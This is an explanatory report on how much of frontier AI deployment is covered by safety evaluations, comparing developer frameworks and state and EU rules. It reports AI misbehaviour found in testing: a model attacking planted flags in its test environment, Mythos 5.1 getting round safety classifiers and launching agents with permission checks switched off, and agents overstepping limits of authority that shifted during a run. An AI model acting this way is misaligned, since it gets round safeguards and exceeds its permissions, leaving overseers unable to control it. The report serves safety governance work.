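# What Fraction of Frontier AI Deployments Pass Through Safety Evaluations

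## From training run to public product: where safety evaluations happen

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run safety evaluations, which test whether a model can cause, or tends to cause, serious harm. They usually publish results for a flagship model on the day it goes on sale.

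A company rarely deploys a model just once and in one form. Its staff use the model before the public does, customers get it with different tools and restrictions, related models follow, and the developer keeps changing the product after launch. Some of these versions have been tested for safety separately, while others rely on tests of a closely related model. For many, nobody outside the company knows whether they were tested. No complete count exists, and the fraction of deployments that have been tested depends partly on what one counts as a deployment.

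### Models, configurations and copies

A model, in the narrow sense, is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. When someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg, the computer uses the weights to produce the words of the answer.

Weights always run as part of a configuration, which consists of the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally does not see), the tools, the scaffolding, the computing budget and the safeguards. A bank's customer service chatbot and a programmer's coding assistant may share the same weights, but they are different configurations because the first is instructed to discuss only accounts and the second can run commands on a computer. Scaffolding, which developers often call a harness, is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or several attempts without changing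 its weights. For example, scaffolding lets a travel assistant remember a customer's budget and try a second airline when the first is full.

The weights can differ as well. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. A snapshot is a dated version of a released model. For example, a shop that built its order-tracking bot on the June version may keep that version while other customers move to September's. A fine-tuned variant is an existing model that has been trained further, as when a hospital group trains one on its own discharge letters so that new drafts match its house style. Companies use these terms differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also uses "snapshot" for copies saved during training, which are checkpoints as defined here.

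Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two configurations with identical weights. Fable is on general sale and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to it. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version in November 2026, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

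OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on things other than its weights. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised payments and leaked data. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced them in 18.8% of cases. Adding a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval cut that rate to 8.0%, with no change to the weights. The policy lowered the newer GPT-6 Astra's rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%, so the effect of a configuration change on one model is a poor guide to its effect on the next.

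### What the tests measure, and where developers report them

Safety evaluations come in two main kinds. A dangerous capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, the model has to write working attacks on recently disclosed software flaws. Among three related models, Astra scored 31.5%, GPT-6 Sol at most 5.5%, and GPT-6 Luna 0%. These testers want to see the model at its strongest, and refusals get in the way, so they often use a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual safeguards.

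An alignment evaluation measures how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives its users or respects limits. In one such evaluation, OpenAI took very hard hacking puzzles and planted a second flag (the token that marks a puzzle as solved) inside the testing equipment, where a well-behaved model would not look. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that two planted services in unusually difficult puzzles provide limited evidence about other tasks.

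Astra is thus both better at hacking and, on this test, more obedient. The two kinds of evaluation measure different things, and a configuration can go through one without the other.

Developers report these tests in a system card, or model card, as some call it. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, traces the format to a short document that listed a model's intended use and evaluation data, and argues that frontier developers now use it to publicly justify releasing a model. Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models is 124 pages long. Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover all its models at a given date, not just the newest.

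The card reflects the developer's safety framework, a published policy on when it tests models and what it does about the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine defined capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add protections, and nine addressed when to run evaluations, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment. Frameworks and now some laws also name triggers, events that require a new evaluation or report.

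OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, requires robust safeguards before deployment for models at the High level, and during development for models at the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

### The life of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, and kept adding to its system card as related products appeared, so it is a convenient model to follow.

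During training, only the developer's researchers and their automated systems handle the weights. Safeguards at this stage mostly protect the weights from theft and keep the model out of systems it doesn't need. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It tightened them again, encrypting Astra's checkpoints and narrowing access to them, after judging that Astra might reach the Critical level in hacking. Developers also evaluate selected checkpoints during training. Anthropic generally tests several, then bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

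The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it. OpenAI's employees use Astra as a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with little supervision. OpenAI monitors all such tool-using work for misbehaviour, and the monitoring system pages people who can stop a job. Astra models must go through what OpenAI calls blocking alignment evaluations before any internal use, then a period of restricted use before they reach staff more widely. OpenAI described those evaluations as new, which implies that its earlier models reached employees without them. Its framework also doesn't apply the same rule to every model. In the text that METR quotes, a model at the High level needs security controls during development but needs the full safeguards only before deployment.

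Staff use also produces safety evidence. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers (programs that screen for forbidden content) and, very rarely, launching helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Monitoring is not an evaluation before use, because it finds problems when staff are already using the model.

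External deployment means making a model available to anyone outside the company that built it. Evaluation is most regular and most public at this stage. Developers run most of the tests in a system card shortly before release, when the model is nearly finished and they must decide whether to release it. For example, OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to simulate how Astra would behave in its coding tool, and found roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. After release, customers run Astra through OpenAI's products, while OpenAI operates the safeguards around it, including classifiers and a version of the monitoring system it uses on its own staff's work.

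Even so, the tests in one card do not all cover the configuration that customers use. OpenAI ran its main tests of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, without the safeguards that customers encounter. It ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. Gray Swan, an outside testing firm, attacked a checkpoint with safeguards enabled. Two of Astra's biology scores come from a helpful-only version. Anthropic states that its results are for the final version unless it says otherwise, but for much of its biology testing it reports that the experts generally worked with an earlier helpful-only checkpoint. Each choice has a sound reason, since a test without safeguards shows what the model could do if they failed, and a test with them is closer to what a customer encounters. But a reader who wants to know whether Astra has gone through a given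 test has to check which version was tested and whether its safeguards were on.

Developers release special versions alongside the main model or soon after it. They commonly evaluate these versions, but often less extensively. On September 22 OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Sol went through separate biology tests for the Critical level, but Luna did not, because it had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level. Vetted users doing authorised defensive work can also get versions of both models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. Anthropic says that for models that do not advance the frontier, it may skip the most laborious studies, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, since the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment.

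A week later, on September 29, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on the same Astra weights in a new harness. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, keeps working on a time budget, and communicates with its user by text message, email and Slack. OpenAI reran selected alignment tests in the new harness and wrote new ones for long-running work. In one of the new tests, dots carried out a chain of related tasks in which the limits of their authority shifted, often without anyone telling them. They moderately overstepped those limits in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. A test that ends after a single task could not have detected this pattern. There were no severe cases, and OpenAI notes that similar situations can arise in ordinary coding sessions.

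Later updates are the least settled stage. The developer makes them, usually behind the same safeguards. A prominent product such as dots gets an appendix, but a small change to weights or instructions has no launch day to attach an appendix to. A product can also keep its name after the weights that were first tested have changed. OpenAI mentions that the scores it now gives for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

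### Tested, found acceptable, or released with safeguards

Saying that a model "passed through" an evaluation may mean only that someone ran the test. It may also mean that the result was acceptable, or that it was worrying and the developer added safeguards before releasing the model. Astra's card has examples of all of these. In biology, OpenAI found Astra below the Critical threshold. It scored 0.528 on a task about predicting which virus shells will package correctly, against a threshold of 0.600. In cybersecurity, Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI strengthened its protections and then put the model on sale, as its framework allows.

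Developers sometimes add safeguards without determining whether a model has reached the capability threshold that calls for them. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, but it treats the model as if it could and applies the corresponding protections. It concluded that the model falls short of a higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons and the replacement of rare experts.

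A test can also be inconclusive. When Anthropic measured how well a helpful-only Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, the score fell within the range for one of its thresholds on harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have become too easy to distinguish between models and because its targets were simulated people. Even a clear conclusion can be hard for outsiders to check. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next version's card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not crossed the higher biology threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have crossed it.

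Each company reaches verdicts using its own thresholds and judgement, so counts of verdicts are hard to compare across companies. Whether someone ran a test depends less on judgement. From here on, a configuration has "passed through" an evaluation if someone ran that evaluation on it, whatever the result. Coverage is the share of deployed configurations that have passed through a stated evaluation. Stronger claims are worded separately, with phrases such as "found acceptable" or "released with added safeguards".

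### Why the fraction matters

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos. It inferred that Fable's level of alignment would be similar, "given that they are the same underlying model". That may well be right, but configurations of the same model can behave differently. Anthropic found, for example, that the safety instructions in its chat product improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests without any change to the weights.

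OpenAI gave an early warning of the same kind in the card for o1, one of its first reasoning models. According to Samadi, the company tested a near-final version and cautioned that the production model might perform differently, since the final weights and system prompt could change. It added that its results were a lower bound on the risk, because more prompting, fine-tuning, scaffolding or longer runs might bring out further abilities. Deployed versions commonly differ from tested ones in these same respects. A published test result applies only to the configuration tested, so readers have to judge how much any differences matter.

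## How the fraction changes with what is counted

Coverage is a simple division:

coverage = evaluated configurations ÷ deployed configurations

The numerator and denominator each need a rule about what to include, and reasonable rules can give quite different answers for the same products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used AI agents, which are products that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. Seven of the 30 (23%) had a system card covering catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. Four (13%) had a card about the agent itself and not just the underlying model. For three (10%), it found documented testing by an outside party. Any of these figures could be described as "the share of agents with safety evaluations".

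### What counts as evaluated

An "evaluation" can mean a single hacking test or the full set of tests that a safety framework calls for, so anyone reporting a coverage figure has to specify which they mean. For instance, GPT-6 Luna counts as covered if any biology test is enough, but not if coverage requires OpenAI's separate tests for the Critical level, which Luna did not undergo.

A counting rule also needs a threshold for how much evidence of a test is enough. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) graded reports from 0 to 3 on topics such as bias and privacy. A report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention like "We check for X", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to make sense of the result. The reports that developers published at release averaged 0.72, so many of them would count as evaluations only under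 a very generous rule, if at all. Reports by outsiders averaged 2.62, but part of the gap exists because the researchers found outside reports by searching for evaluations, which would miss outsiders who tested nothing. The study didn't cover dangerous capabilities, but the same grading problem arises there.

Who ran the test also matters, because a developer can test versions that nobody else has access to, while an outsider has less reason to be lenient. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) of all kinds, not only safety. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. The rate of developer-only reporting was 0.8% for safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks, so a rule that accepts only outside tests would remove few of the safety results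 in this collection. The choice of tester could still change some scores. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

The hardest choice is whether to require that the test used the exact configuration that customers or staff use. Published records often don't let a reader check this. Different sources can call the same model "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", but only "gpt-4-0613" identifies a particular snapshot. Of the roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure in the collection, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, and 95.6% lacked the maximum output length. Records of agent tests always lacked information about the agent's planning setup and its limits.

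Whether a test was finished before launch is easier to establish. A test finished a month after launch can still give customers useful information, but it can't have influenced the developer's decision to launch. A count on launch day may therefore differ from one at the end of the year, and both are legitimate. Outsiders can't count private tests, though these can lead a developer to fix a problem just as published ones can.

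### What counts as deployed

Outside researchers usually start with public products. Staufer and colleagues left out limited early releases and products that companies use only internally. When a company sold both a ready-made agent and a tool for building similar ones, they counted the two as one entry and described the most capable version a customer could readily set up. In their social impact study, Reuel and colleagues included versions that the original developer had fine-tuned, but not versions made by the wider community. These rules suited the two projects, which relied largely on public documents, but they also exclude many of the deployments that outsiders know least about.

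A developer's own list would be much longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says it could include several checkpoints, internal research models, preview builds for partners, fine-tuned variants for particular customers, weights copied to a customer's data centre, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. The paper uses the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of auditing the most visible system and treating the result as representative of the rest. The finding about that system may be correct while a riskier one elsewhere in the company goes unexamined.

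The fraction also depends on when a change counts as a new configuration. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can alter a product's risks by relaxing a filter, swapping one safety classifier for another, or sending some users' requests to a different model at certain times of day. If every such difference counts, the number of configurations grows quickly. A product with five optional tools, each on or off, and three levels of reasoning effort has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 96 configurations from one set of weights. A developer that tested one of them would have coverage of about 1%, and adding a sixth tool would halve that.

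A more workable rule is to group configurations unless the difference could plausibly change the result of the stated evaluation. A new colour scheme in a coding app wouldn't change it, but permission to run commands without asking might. The rule leaves room for judgement, so a developer can raise its own coverage by grouping broadly. It is therefore better to write the grouping rule down before counting starts.

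### An invented developer with 40 configurations

A hypothetical developer deploys 40 configurations in one year. It runs its full set of safety evaluations only on four flagship models. Each of its fine-tuned variants belongs to a single business customer, so these are external deployments, but the public can't use them.

| Group | Configurations | Went through the full set | Share of all use | Days in service, each |
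|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 4 | Yes | 70% | 300 |
| High-compute modes of the flagships | 2 | No | 5% | 300 |
| Later snapshots of the flagships | 6 | No | 15% | 100 |
| Internal-only models | 8 | No | 1% | 75 |
| Fine-tuned variants | 20 | No | 9% | 150 |

Strict coverage counts only configurations that went through the tests themselves. Here it is 4/40, or 10%.

Inherited coverage also counts configurations similar to a tested one. Suppose the developer argues that the high-compute modes and the later snapshots are similar enough to the flagships for the results to carry over. Inherited coverage is then (4 + 2 + 6)/40 = 12/40, or 30%. The extra 20 percentage points come from that argument, not from further testing, so they are only as reliable as the evidence that the differences don't affect the result.

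Excluding the internal models and the fine-tuned variants leaves 12 public configurations, for which strict coverage is 4/12 (33%) and inherited coverage is 12/12 (100%). If the variants are included because customers outside the company use them, there are 32 external deployments, and strict coverage is 12.5% and inherited coverage 37.5%. The developer could accurately announce that its safety evaluations cover 100% of its public products, even though 36 of its 40 configurations never went through them.

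Other counting rules would change the fraction further, such as counting only tests by outside evaluators. If outside evaluators had tested only two of the flagships, strict coverage under that rule would be 2/40, or 5%.

### Counting some configurations more than others

In a plain count, a flagship with millions of users counts the same as a variant with one customer. Weighted coverage gives each configuration a weight, then divides the total weight of the covered configurations by the total weight of all configurations. A plain count is the special case in which every weight is 1.

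For capability, the simplest weight is 1 for configurations above some threshold and 0 for the rest. Suppose that four of the invented developer's configurations are good enough at hacking to cross such a threshold: one flagship, its high-compute mode and two internal models. The developer's coverage then looks like this:

| Weight | Question it suits | Strict | Inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | What share of its configurations has the developer covered? | 10% | 30% |
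| Usage | How likely is a typical request to reach a covered configuration? | 70% | 90% |
| Time in service | What share of the total days in service belongs to covered configurations? | 20% | 40% |
| Capability | What share of the configurations most able to do harm has the developer covered? | 25% | 50% |

Measuring coverage by usage works well for harms that grow with the number of conversations, such as poor medical advice, but badly for rare and severe harms. If one of the two internal models above the hacking threshold accounted for 0.1% of use and the developer tested it, strict coverage would rise only from 70% to 70.1% by usage, but from 10% to 12.5% by count and from 25% to 50% by capability. This matters because, as Brundage and colleagues note, deployments that a company never announces could contribute disproportionately to its risk. The fraction also depends on the unit of use,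 since a few employees running coding agents all night are a tiny share of users but could account for a sizeable share of the text that the company's models produce.

Measuring coverage by time in service helps to spot late tests. The table assumes that the developer tested all its flagships before launch. If it had tested one of them 60 days after launch, the count at the end of the year would still be 10%, while coverage by time would fall from 20% to 19%. But a configuration in service for a single day hardly affects this measure, however much damage it could do in that day.

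Weighting by capability comes closest to what most people worry about, but it is the hardest weighting to apply. Anyone calculating the fraction has to estimate an untested model's capability from general benchmarks or related models. If the estimate is so low that the model falls below the threshold, the model is left out of the calculation and coverage looks better than it is. Using test scores directly as weights doesn't solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra scored more than five times as high as GPT-6 Sol on one of OpenAI's hacking tests, but that doesn't mean Astra is more than five times as dangerous.

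For severe risks, a count limited to the most capable configurations is probably the most informative single figure, provided the developer explains how it estimated their capability. It is reasonable to report coverage by usage as well, but it is a poor substitute for this count.

### When developers don't disclose everything

So far, all of the invented developer's records have been visible. Outsiders normally see only part of such records, and they have to distinguish configurations that nobody tested from those they have no information about. Staufer and colleagues did this in their index by writing "None" when they had confirmed that something was absent and "None found" when they had just not found it.

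Partial information still puts limits on coverage. Let D be the number of deployed configurations, P the number that the evidence shows to have passed through the evaluation, and U the number that the evidence shows not to have done so. The true number that passed through must be at least P. It can't be more than D − U, which is what it would be if the developer had tested every configuration it kept quiet about. Dividing by D gives:

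P/D ≤ coverage ≤ (D − U)/D

The gap between the two ends is (D − P − U)/D, which is simply the share of configurations with no information either way.

Suppose the invented developer publishes system cards for its four flagships, admits that it didn't rerun the tests on the six snapshots, and says nothing about the other 30 configurations. An outsider can conclude that strict coverage is between 10% (4/40) and 85% (34/40). If the developer then admits that it didn't test the 20 fine-tuned variants either, the upper end drops to 35% (14/40). If it had published nothing, the range would be 0% to 100%. The true figure is 10% in every case, because the developer did the same testing each time.

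Any published figure should include both ends of the range, because reporting only one creates bad incentives. Reporting only the upper end makes a developer that admits to gaps look worse than one that stays silent, and reporting only the lower end gives a developer no more credit for a private test than for no test.

Missing information can leave a very wide range of possible fractions. In the AI Agent Index, three of the 30 agents had documented outside testing and 23 had no information about it. Even if outsiders had tested none of the remaining four, the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 87%. Similarly, China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) lists 31 of 857 releases with published results, which is a minimum for how many the companies tested.

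These calculations assume that outsiders know D, which they often don't. Someone who knew only about the invented developer's 12 public configurations would see four that passed through the tests and six that didn't, and would put strict coverage between 33% and 50%. That range is correct for the public products, but the range for everything the developer deploys is 10% to 85%, and the true figure is 10%, well below the public range. An auditor could narrow the wider range by checking a random sample of the undisclosed configurations, but would need the full list to draw the sample.

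The same method gives weighted coverage if weights replace the counts. The flagships account for 70% of use, and the six snapshots, which the developer says it didn't retest, account for 15%. Strict coverage by usage is therefore between 70% and 85%. The range is only this narrow because the 30 undisclosed configurations, including all eight internal models, make up just 15% of use.

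## Which models the rules say must be evaluated

Most triggers for a new evaluation or report in safety frameworks and laws depend on a judgement, such as whether a model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones or whether its abilities have changed "materially". The developer usually makes that judgement. The triggers also tend to require a written analysis of a model's risks, not a new test of every configuration. A developer can therefore follow all the rules and still have low strict coverage.

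As METR's comparison showed, not every framework deals with timing in the first place. Anthropic's and OpenAI's both do, in rather different ways.

### Anthropic's triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the newest listed when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

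Anthropic's policy relies mainly on Risk Reports, which the company has committed to publish every three to six months. Each report covers every model it has publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. For each model, Anthropic must describe the capability and alignment evaluations and their results.

A model used solely by Anthropic's staff goes into a report only if the company has determined that the model's risks could "significantly exceed" those of models in earlier reports. Only two kinds of risk count. One is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model that people rely on heavily could sabotage their work. The other is automated research, where AI could replace or greatly speed up large teams of human researchers. Any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically.

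An internal model that was far better at biology than anything on the market would not qualify for that reason alone. This makes some sense because Anthropic's staff are unlikely to use the model to make a weapon. But someone could steal the weights, and Anthropic's recommendations for the industry list theft as a route to catastrophic misuse.

Anthropic must also publish an analysis between reports if it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than any model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same within 30 days for an internal model with the heightened risks described above. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes the determination, not when staff start using the model, so employees could work with it for some time before outsiders learn of its risks. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss whether its decision to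 deploy the model internally still appears reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has separate sections on unreleased models and on the company's review before internal deployment.

Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, provided it justifies the grouping, which counts here as inherited coverage. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

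### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's own policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines "severe harm" as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or costing hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, sets a much lower threshold, which a single incident can meet by killing more than 50 people or costing more than $1 billion.

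Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI runs "in-scope" models through capability evaluations during development and before deployment. It tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale, whereas at the High level in biology, safeguards against misuse have to be ready only before external deployment. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

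In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting this framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The existing version remained in use, and OpenAI was still applying it to Astra in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1.

OpenAI has since put more emphasis on triggers earlier in a model's life. In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. It was working on a framework to put this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

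The Frontier Governance Framework is more explicit about what happens when a model changes. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but covers internally deployed ones only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets round human oversight. All models in scope go through evaluations before deployment. For models subject to EU law, OpenAI must update its report to regulators if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting a model's risks no longer hold. OpenAI's examples of possible causes are further training that materially changes a model's abilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

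Every six months, OpenAI also considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It sees no need to do so if any of these conditions holds:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU Code.

The exception for an upcoming release is generous, because customers may keep using the older model long after its successor arrives. The allowance for similarly safe models lets a new model inherit coverage from one the developer has already assessed, so the developer doesn't have to repeat the work for, say, a smaller and weaker version. But the developer still needs enough evidence about the new model to show that it is similarly safe, because a model that is weaker overall could have been fine-tuned to be better at hacking.

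OpenAI may also run "lighter-touch" tests when it releases an updated model, but the framework doesn't require them. Not every kind of risk leads to a test before release, either. OpenAI considers monitoring after release the better way to deal with many risks of harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns. A model could therefore meet the framework's requirements without a manipulation test of the kind Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1.

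The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

| Event | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | New analysis if misalignment or automated-research risks significantly exceed those already analysed | Assessment in some cases, for the risk of a model getting round oversight |
| More capable checkpoint | New analysis once deployed, if Anthropic judges the increase in capability (public models) or risk (internal models) significant | Evaluations before deployment, if the model is in scope |
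| Fine-tuning | No separate trigger | Updated report under EU law if capabilities materially change |
| New tools | No separate trigger | Updated report under EU law if risk materially increases |
| Update after release | No separate trigger, but the next regular report covers all public models | Optional light test, plus a six-monthly decision on updating the report |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group |

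Anthropic's policy has no separate trigger for fine-tuning or new tools, so these changes create a duty to evaluate only if the result meets one of the policy's general conditions. Anthropic may still test them when the policy doesn't require it.

### State laws and "extensive" internal use

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how two American state laws, a federal bill and the EU's rules treat models that companies use internally. They found that it is often unclear whether the rules apply to internal use, that assessments happen at fixed points while internal systems keep changing, and that regulators lack the information they need to notice a problem. Their evidence is the text of the rules, so it shows what a company could avoid but not whether any company has done so.

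California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Their provisions on internal use are nearly identical. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a transparency report only when a model leaves the company. But large developers must also publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review these assessments when they decide to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

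Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long or how much staff use a model, how closely the company has connected it to other systems, or how far the company relies on its output. These readings can conflict. Suppose 3,000 employees each ask one internal model a question a day, while three researchers let another run experiments around the clock. Only the first model is in extensive use if the test is the number of users, but the second qualifies instead if the test is reliance and access to other systems.

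It is also unclear when the review is due. The laws tie it to a decision, but a company may never make a single decision to start using a model extensively. For example, a few engineers might try it, then other teams ask for access, then someone connects it to the code base, and after two months the company depends on it.

Both laws also require large developers to send regulators a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is more frequent than any other regular reporting that Kwon and Casper examined, and it gives regulators some information about models that the public never sees. But developers don't have to provide the underlying results, methods or incident logs, and neither law provides an independent way to check the summaries. If a developer writes that the risk from its internal models is low, the regulator can't tell whether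 the developer tested all of them thoroughly or only one briefly.

The laws again rely on the developer to judge changes to existing models. Its framework must explain how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The developer therefore writes the criterion, applies it and reports the outcome, but it must also publish the criterion, so outsiders can at least criticise a weak one.

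### The European rules and the federal bill

The EU's AI Act covers internal use less directly. It applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use", but its provisions on general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market. Under a recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff normally use a model through a system with tools and connections, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models in operational use inside companies. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they think a company couldn't use this exemption for AI that speeds up the development of its commercial models. They acknowledge that key boundaries remain untested.

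The obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. A Code of Practice sets out how developers that sign it can meet them, with extra measures for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm. The Code's triggers are the most specific in the four sets of rules that Kwon and Casper compare. They include changes in the computing power used for training or for answering requests, and in what a model can access or do. A developer must update its report on a model when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has gained tools or more computing time. Here too, the developer decides what is material. It must act when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety.

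Even when the Code applies to an internal model, regulators may learn little about it. On Kwon and Casper's reading, developers must file a detailed report, which contains the evaluation results, only when they place a model on the market. For models that stay inside the company, regulators would mainly see a high-level description of the developer's processes. This reading is hard to reconcile with the recital, under which many internal models would count as placed on the market.

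Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA) in September 2025, and it was still a bill when Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026. It would require developers of advanced AI to give the government code, training data and weights on request, and would ban them from deploying a model without complying. But "deploy" in the bill means giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper describe a company that trains a model with 10²⁶ computing operations and uses it only to automate its own research. The company would arguably have to hand over materials on request, but the ban would not affect a model it never releases.

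| Event | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Review of assessments when deciding on "extensive" use, plus quarterly summaries | Probably covered when the model runs as part of a system in service |
| More capable checkpoint | Transparency report before external deployment of a new frontier model | Evaluation when the change in training computing power crosses a threshold |
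| Fine-tuning | Disclosure if the change meets the developer's own criterion | Updated report if capabilities change materially |
| New tools | Disclosure if the change meets the developer's own criterion | Evaluation when the change in access crosses a threshold, and an updated report if capabilities change materially |
| Update after release | Disclosure if the change meets the developer's own criterion | Updated report if the change undermines the safety case |
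| Who decides | The developer, under criteria in its published framework | The developer, on "reasonable grounds" |

AIREA would work differently from both, by treating deployment as a single event and adding an annual update to Congress.

### What regulators can find out

Regulators learn about public products from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, even if the developer tells them nothing. They don't have these sources for internal models. This is a problem under AIREA in particular, because the government could demand a model's weights and training data, but it would first have to know that the developer had a model worth asking about.

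New York's law partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years. California has no such register. But as Kwon and Casper note, New York's register lists developers, not the models they run internally, so the regulator can't use it to determine the size of each developer's denominator in the coverage formula.

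Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents. The deadline is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, but 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California protects certain employees who report safety concerns, while New York's law has no equivalent protection. These rules can reveal a model that has caused trouble, but an untested model that hasn't yet caused any can go unnoticed.

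### A model assessed in January and changed every day

The hardest problem for all these rules is a model that changes gradually. Kwon and Casper imagine an internal system that a company assesses in January. Every day in February, the company fine-tunes it, connects it to more tools and adjusts how staff use it. By March its abilities may be substantially different. But if each change is immaterial under the company's own criterion, none triggers a disclosure. The next quarterly summary still falls due, but without the underlying evaluation data.

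Suppose the January version solves 40 of 200 tasks in a hacking test, a score of 20%, and each day's changes enable it to solve one more. After the 28 days of February, it solves 68, or 34%. The company counts a change as material if it raises the score by at least five percentage points, but each day's changes raise it by only half a point.

The company may be acting in good faith. With 200 tasks and a score near 20%, chance alone typically shifts the result by about three points between runs, so a half-point change is too small to detect. Testing every day wouldn't help if the company compared each result only with the previous day's. Over the whole month, however, the score rises 14 points, well beyond what chance would normally produce.

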